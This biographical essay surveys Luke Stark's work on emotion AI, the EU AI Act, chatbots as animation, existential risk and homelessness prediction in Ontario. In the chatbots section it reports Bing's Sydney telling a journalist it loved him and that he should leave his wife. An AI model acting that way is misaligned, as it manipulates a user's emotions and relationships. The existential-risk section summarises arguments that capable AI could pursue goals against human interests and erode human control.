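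Stark concludes that inferences about "personality, criminality or emotional state" are conjectural and "thus inappropriate for automation". That conclusion is too hasty, because diagnosis is conjectural too, as he admits, and medical screening has the same problem with false alarms. He wrote in 2023 that even spotting abnormalities in medical images "struggle[s] at scale". But in January 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

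A shadow on a mammogram is a clue, and software can evidently learn to interpret it. This fits the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 argument that people can trust a model because it predicts well, even if nobody understands the process behind the data. Stark discusses Breiman's argument but doesn't really answer it.

A biopsy can show whether software was right about a tumour, but there is no comparable test for a mood, where the best evidence is usually what the person says. Predictions of criminality are also hard to check, because the records that might confirm them show whom the police arrested, which is not the same as who committed crimes. So Stark's conclusion is right about emotion and character, but the reason is that nobody can properly check the software's answers, not that it infers them from clues.

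Stark also makes a more modest proposal that is easier to defend. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt want companies to justify risky inferences about people before using them, and Stark suggests that regulators could use his distinction to judge those justifications. He calls the distinction a heuristic and admits that it is idealised.

### Emotion detection in classrooms

Companies already sell emotion AI to schools. *Automated empathy in education* (McStay, 2022) describes tools that gauge children's expressions, attention and engagement. Stark and Nathalie DiBerardino of Western University criticised such systems in a 2023 paper, "(Anti)-Intentional Harms". In *Emotion AI in education*, a podcast episode from Education Technology Society, DiBerardino also discussed products whose makers claim they can detect attention, concentration and interest.

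The title uses "intentional" in the philosophical sense, to describe mental states that are about something. On an evaluative theory, frustration is about something, such as a hard sum. Basic emotion theory treats emotions more like reflexes, which software can detect without information about their cause.

Emotion AI might mark a girl who frowns at a page of fractions as frustrated or disengaged. She may be concentrating, annoyed with the boy next to her, or in need of glasses. The software can't tell the teacher why she is frowning. The teacher could ask her, but if the school trusts the software more than the girl, her account counts for less, and she may learn to look attentive whether or not she is following the lesson. *Problematic Paradigms*, a student poster that Stark supervised in 2022, argues that these systems disempower children for related reasons.

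This is a strong case, because nobody can easily check the labels and pupils can hardly refuse the camera. But the argument is conceptual, and teachers misread faces too. A fair test would compare the software's mistakes with those of a teacher watching thirty pupils.

### Better design and better accuracy

People who build such systems can reply that the faults are fixable. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) examine whether software that detects students' emotions is biased against some groups. They point out that standard census categories can miss differences that matter in a particular setting. One of them, Ryan Baker, has long worked on detectors that use students' actions in tutoring software, such as pausing or repeating a mistake, and need no camera.

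Detecting boredom from a child's clicks answers some of Stark's objections. Clicks reveal less about race than a face does, and a tutoring program can use them to offer a hint, which does little harm if the guess is wrong. But someone still has to decide what counts as boredom, so even a better-designed detector relies on a theory of emotion, as Stark and Hoey found that these systems do.

Stark's arguments about bad science would lose their force if emotion recognition software became very accurate, but two other objections would get stronger. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, accepts that technical progress may make predictions reliable, but argues that a system that could read emotions would make it easier to manipulate people. Prégent (2026) argues that accuracy does not by itself justify emotion recognition and may sometimes be a reason to restrict it, because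 people value being able to choose what they show. A nervous job applicant who manages to look calm would lose that choice if the interviewer's software detected the nervousness.

In 2024 Stark discussed these questions with leading developers of emotion AI on a conference panel about what to do with the technology over the next three decades. The other participants included Rosalind Picard, a pioneer of affective computing who co-founded Affectiva, a company that sold software for reading facial expressions, and Daniel McDuff, Picard's former doctoral student. The design researcher Noura Howell lists the panel among her publications.

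### European law

Stark and Hutson had looked to Europe for support. In 2021 the European Union's data protection authorities called for a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for cases such as some health purposes. The EU's AI Act contains a narrower ban, in effect since 2 February 2025, that covers emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

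The reasons in the Act's preamble are close to Stark's. Lawmakers doubted the scientific basis of these systems because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also worried about the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor.

The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as faces, voices and movements. A camera that labels pupils as bored is therefore illegal, but software that infers boredom from their answers to maths problems generally falls outside the ban. A shop can still analyse customers' faces for emotion, though the Act classes such systems as high-risk and sets extra rules for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026, but not lifting the ban in workplaces and schools.

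Separate bans in the Act cover some of what Stark and Hutson call physiognomic AI. Companies may not use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, and nobody may use profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

### *Reordering Emotion*

Stark's book, *Reordering Emotion*, will cover the history behind these arguments. It will start in the 1940s with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and continue through affective computing to social media and today's AI.

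He previewed the book in a talk at McGill University, when its title was still *Ordering Emotion*. According to The McGill Tribune's *Luke Stark discusses how digital media exploits emotions in feminist tech series*, he described Facebook's reaction icons as "structured data about emotional expression". He argued that computing had revived older, largely discredited ideas of emotion as something measurable in the body, and that these ideas had helped to justify colonialism and misogyny. He also said that Apple's Memoji, cartoon faces that copy the user's expressions, were a cover for collecting data to improve facial recognition. The newspaper reports no evidence for this accusation. In August 2026 Western's website still listed the book as under contract with the MIT Press and gave no publication date.

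## Chatbots, existential risk and public work in Canada, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot, which used the name Sydney, produced messages saying that it wanted to be alive, that it loved Roose, and that he should leave his wife. Roose was "deeply unsettled". Like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, Sydney ran on a large language model. People began to argue about whether such systems might be conscious.

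Stark had worked on animation in social media early in his career, and he thought ChatGPT resembled a cartoon, with text as the medium of animation. He first made this case in "ChatGPT is Mickey Mouse", a short essay in a 2023 group post on language models at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He developed it into a conference paper the next year.

### What makes a chatbot a character

In *Animation and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Stark takes his definition of animation from the anthropologist Teri Silvio. People animate a thing outside themselves when they project human qualities, such as will or personality, onto it. Cartoons, puppets and virtual avatars all count. Stark's usual example is Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in the film *Cast Away*.

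Silvio contrasts animation with performance. An actor normally plays one role at a time with one body, whereas many people can work together on one animated character, as they do with a Chinese dragon puppet. The audience also fills in most of an animated character's detail, which its makers leave out, so two dots and a curve can look like a cheerful face.

To explain how this works in software, Stark borrows the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of a "grammar of action", a fixed set of basic moves, with rules for combining them, that a system uses to represent what people do. A delivery app, for example, might represent a courier's day as a series of pick-ups and drop-offs. Punch and Judy's stock gestures and catchphrases also form a grammar of action. In a large language model, the basic units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the rules are probabilities. The model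 calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats.

That alone would produce plausible text but not much of a character. OpenAI then had people rate the model's answers and trained it further on those ratings. It also gave ChatGPT what Stark described to Lowey as "a first-person singular interface", with quirks of human conversation. A search engine might report that three pages match a query, but a chatbot might reply "I found three pages you might like", which encourages the user to imagine that someone found them.

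Stark believes this voice is part of the reason chatbots became so popular. His view has some support, because OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020 without causing nearly as much excitement. But ChatGPT was also free and better at following instructions, so it's hard to say how much the voice contributed. There is clearer evidence that people get attached to simple programs that talk. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and some users reacted to it with intense emotion.

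### The people behind the character

People tend to overlook the animators behind a popular character. Stark's list of ChatGPT's animators includes OpenAI's staff and low-paid workers in Kenya who helped train its models to avoid toxic text. It also includes people OpenAI doesn't pay, namely everyone whose writing went into the training data, including the dead, and users, who type the prompts and do much of the imagining.

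He suggests that this could matter in copyright cases, because American courts are more likely to accept copying as fair use if the copier transforms the original. Stark argues that a model may be less transformative if it follows the rules of human language without adding meaning of its own. But in early rulings in June 2025, two judges in California sided with AI companies on fair use, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

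### Is the life only an illusion?

Stark concludes that recognising chatbots as persons would make as much sense as recognising a Disney film as one. He says that seeing ChatGPT as animation "entirely forecloses the need" to consider whether it is sentient or has rights.

His argument doesn't support that conclusion. People often project the wrong feelings onto dogs, as when an owner sees guilt in a nervous dog, but dogs do have feelings. If people would find a talking machine lifelike whether or not it felt anything, Roose's unease is poor evidence that Sydney was sentient, but it's no evidence that Sydney wasn't.

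Mickey Mouse also differs from a chatbot because Disney's animators decided everything he does. Nobody at Microsoft wrote Sydney's declaration of love, and the company almost certainly didn't want it. The software computed those sentences, and anyone who wants to know whether it has a mind has to ask about that computation, which has no equivalent in a drawing.

Stark also argues that language models handle the form of language but cannot express meaning as people do. He quotes the novelist Neil Gaiman's phrase "information-shaped sentences" and compares such sentences to a photorealistic picture of a pizza, which nobody can eat. As evidence he cites model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models become less and less coherent. He infers that all the meaning comes from the human text. But model collapse shows only that these models need good human text to learn from.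 Children also need exposure to other people's language to learn one, and that doesn't make their sentences meaningless.

The pizza comparison is also flawed because a picture of a pizza can't be eaten, whereas a chatbot's sentence about when a pharmacy closes can be true and help someone get there on time. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains this better. He agrees that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but argues that users treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can learn about the world this way, much as they do from a scientific instrument.

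Other philosophers reject more of Stark's picture. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, question the distinction between appearance and reality that any talk of illusion depends on, and offer ways to understand the chatbot without it. The distinction seems worth keeping, though, because a lonely person who pays for an AI companion has good reason to care whether it feels anything. "A Case for AI Wellbeing", a guest post at Daily Nous, argues that some of today's AIs probably have wellbeing. Stark may be right to doubt this, but to show that he is, he would need to examine what wellbeing requires and whether the software has it, which the comparison with Mickey Mouse doesn't do.

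Stark thinks regulators could use consumer protection law to separate acceptable chatbots from unfair or deceptive ones, and he points to California, which already requires some bots to identify themselves. He also suggests "AI iconoclasm", which would mean asking whether designers should encourage people to see human qualities in software at all. He admits that such limits might conflict with freedom of expression or be impractical.

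Labelling a chatbot as AI is probably not enough by itself. Stark notes that people became attached to ChatGPT even though it identified itself as a language model. Design rules could do more, for example by stopping companion apps from producing messages that beg users to stay.

### Chatbots as therapists

Some people use chatbots as therapists, and Stark and Lowey discussed a University of Toronto study of machine empathy. Participants evaluated written responses from AI, ordinary people and trained crisis responders. They preferred the AI's responses and rated them as more compassionate.

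Stark says this is because companies train these systems "to never say the wrong thing if they can help it", which tired and distracted humans can't manage. He doubts this makes for good therapy. A good therapist sometimes makes a client uncomfortable for the client's benefit, and tells people when they no longer need to come. Stark doubts chatbots would do either, and points out that the companies selling them want customers to "keep paying 30 bucks a month".

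He is right that the study doesn't settle the matter. Readers who rate a reply as compassionate are judging how it sounds, and only a trial that follows patients over time can show whether they get better. But he compares the chatbot with a well-trained therapist, whom many people can't afford or would wait months to see. For them, the alternative may be no help. Some of the faults he lists also look fixable. Developers could train a chatbot to challenge its users and to end treatment, though a company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to make it end treatment.

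Stark also thinks chatbots are of limited use as teaching tools. He isn't sure they would push people to re-examine their beliefs about the world.

### Existential risk

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, have warned that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In the 2024 paper, Stark calls such concerns "hypothetical and self-aggrandizing", and he wants policymakers to concentrate on what companies are building now.

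In 2025 he told Lowey that the worry among "quite eminent computer scientists" reflects how sophisticated the chatbots' language is. He thinks even very smart people in the field have projected abilities and intelligence onto these systems, as Roose did with Sydney.

This may explain why some of them worry, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Their published arguments also rest on other grounds. Pursuit's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* sets out the main argument, that developers may accidentally build a system that pursues goals contrary to human interests and is smart enough to threaten humanity. Hinton compared AI to 10,000 people who all learn whatever any one of them learns. His point is about how easily software shares knowledge, and it would apply even to a system that never held a conversation. In The Conversation, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University argues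 that more capable AI makes large-scale misuse more likely and can erode human control.

None of this requires AI to be alive. A computer worm has no feelings, but it can still shut down a hospital. In this debate, a system has a goal if it reliably selects actions that lead to some result. Stark blurs the point when he writes that people who work on AI safety want to align "soon-to-be sentient AI systems" with human interests. Some of them may expect AI to become sentient, but their argument does not depend on it.

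Stark's claims about sentience need to be tested separately from his claims about ability. On ability, he dismisses talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task) as hype. He also writes that animation "entirely explicates" what ChatGPT and similar chatbots can do.

That second claim now looks wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and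 written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Projection doesn't explain how a chatbot helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, though it helps to explain why people fall in love with chatbots. A human reader might credit a chatbot with understanding because it writes well, but Lean rejects false proofs however well they are written. Claude learned from centuries of human mathematics, but none of the mathematicians it learned from had proved the hypothesis.

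The proof doesn't affect Stark's view of sentience, since a system could presumably prove theorems without feeling anything. It also doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, because that depends on what capable systems pursue as well as what they can do.

### Predicting homelessness in London, Ontario

Stark's doubts about AI's abilities are more convincing when the task is to predict what people will do. When he moved to London, Ontario, in 2020, he read news stories about a model the city was developing to predict who would become chronically homeless. He and Joanna Redden decided to investigate, and in 2023 they won an Insight Grant from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

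The city called its model Chronic Homelessness Artificial Intelligence, or CHAI. Matt Ross writes in Govlaunch's *London, ON uses AI to fight chronic homelessness* that it used people's demographic details and records of the services they used. Its data might show, for instance, that someone of a certain age has no family and has spent 17 of the last 30 days in a shelter. The model then estimated the person's risk of chronic homelessness and listed the features behind the estimate. According to Ross, a small share of clients used 12 times as many resources as others, and the city hoped to help such people before they got to that point.

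Arsenault (2020) reported a 93% success rate for the model in *How AI is helping combat homelessness in Canada during COVID-19*. That figure means little without the rate of chronic homelessness among shelter users. If one in twenty becomes chronically homeless, a model that predicts it for nobody will be right 95% of the time without identifying anyone at risk. It would be more useful for a city to know how many of the people who became chronically homeless the model had flagged, and how many of the people it flagged would have avoided chronic homelessness anyway.

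Stark told Suzanne Elshorafa of Western News in June 2024 that predictive systems are "not nearly as accurate as their proponents claim", and that some are accurate in ways that aren't useful. He contrasted people with asteroids, whose movements are regular enough to predict. He didn't give figures for London. An accurate prediction could be useless if it only repeated what people already knew. Shelter staff, for example, probably don't need software to know that a man who sleeps there most nights is in trouble.

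That August, as Ottawa was turning to similar software, Stark warned in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) that predictions can miss some groups of homeless people. A woman who sleeps on friends' sofas to avoid a violent partner, for example, may leave no record at a shelter. Majid Komeili, a researcher on the Ottawa project, acknowledged in CTV News' *Ottawa latest city to turn to AI to predict chronic homelessness* that bias is a known problem with such products. But he said people are biased too, and two caseworkers may make different recommendations. He thinks software can help caseworkers agree on a common standard and avoid overlooking important details.

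In mid-2024 Stark and Redden were setting up interviews with city officials, non-profit agencies and others involved. They treat AI as the latest in a series of tools for turning homelessness into data, so they are studying the city's wider use of data as well as this model. Interviews are a good way to learn whether caseworkers trust the predictions and what happens to people with low scores, but measuring the model's accuracy would take the city's records. As of late 2026, they do not seem to have published any findings from the interviews.

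### Fellowships and the Starling Centre

In 2023–24 Stark was the first scholar-in-residence at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. According to the institute's *Luke Stark appointed inaugural SRI Scholar-in-Residence*, he planned to classify the kinds of inference that machine learning systems make, so that regulators could judge which ones are reasonable. The plan grew out of his work on conjectural science. He called himself "a huge fan" of AI where its use is appropriate, but said people overestimate how many such cases there are.

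For a lighter project, Stark also hoped to train a machine learning model to decipher the anthropologist Margaret Mead's handwritten notes from the Macy conferences, the meetings of the 1940s and 1950s that shaped cybernetics. He says no human can read the handwriting.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research made Stark a CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar for 2024 to 2026. He was one of ten chosen from 285 applicants, and the first from Western. The award came with $100,000, which he planned to use for his work on animation and homelessness and to involve students in research. CIFAR's profile lists him in its Future Flourishing programme.

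In October 2024 he and three colleagues, Redden, Alissa Centivany and Alison Hearn, launched the Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies, their faculty's first research centre. It grew out of a series of talks about the effects of data gathering and AI on marginalised communities. The four run it as equals, which Stark told Western News was an attempt to build the centre's values into its structure. They named it after the way starlings flock for protection. The centre aims to study how digital technologies affect ordinary people and to influence policy. The journalist Desmond Cole opened it with a talk on facial recognition and surveillance in Canadian policing, and an exhibition in the city showed visitors how to take more control of their data.

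In the summer of 2025 Western University's *Summer 2025 GenAI Challengers* listed Stark as an assistant professor and co-director of the centre.

### Writing and speaking for the public

Stark has written for general readers since the 2014 emoji essay. He has published in outlets including the *National Post*, *The Globe and Mail*, *The Boston Globe* and *Slate*, on subjects including data privacy, gig work and facial recognition. He has also appeared on CBC Radio and the CBC television series *The Nature of Things*.

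In these settings he often sounds more like a historian than a campaigner. He told Western Alumni Magazine (2023) that people keep promising that a new technology will bring the world together, and it doesn't. He said digital media do unite people, but partly by giving them a shared hostility to another group.

He is less gloomy in The Impact Project's *How to think critically about the role of AI in our lives*, a profile from Western. There he calls AI "an aspiration" and says people should first decide what kind of society they want, then ask how these tools could help. He tells his students to talk about "technologies" in the plural, because the singular makes technology sound like one force that drives history. He gives the example of telegraph operators in the 1840s and 1850s, whom companies employed to send railway schedules and stock prices, and who also used the wires to flirt when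 business was slow.
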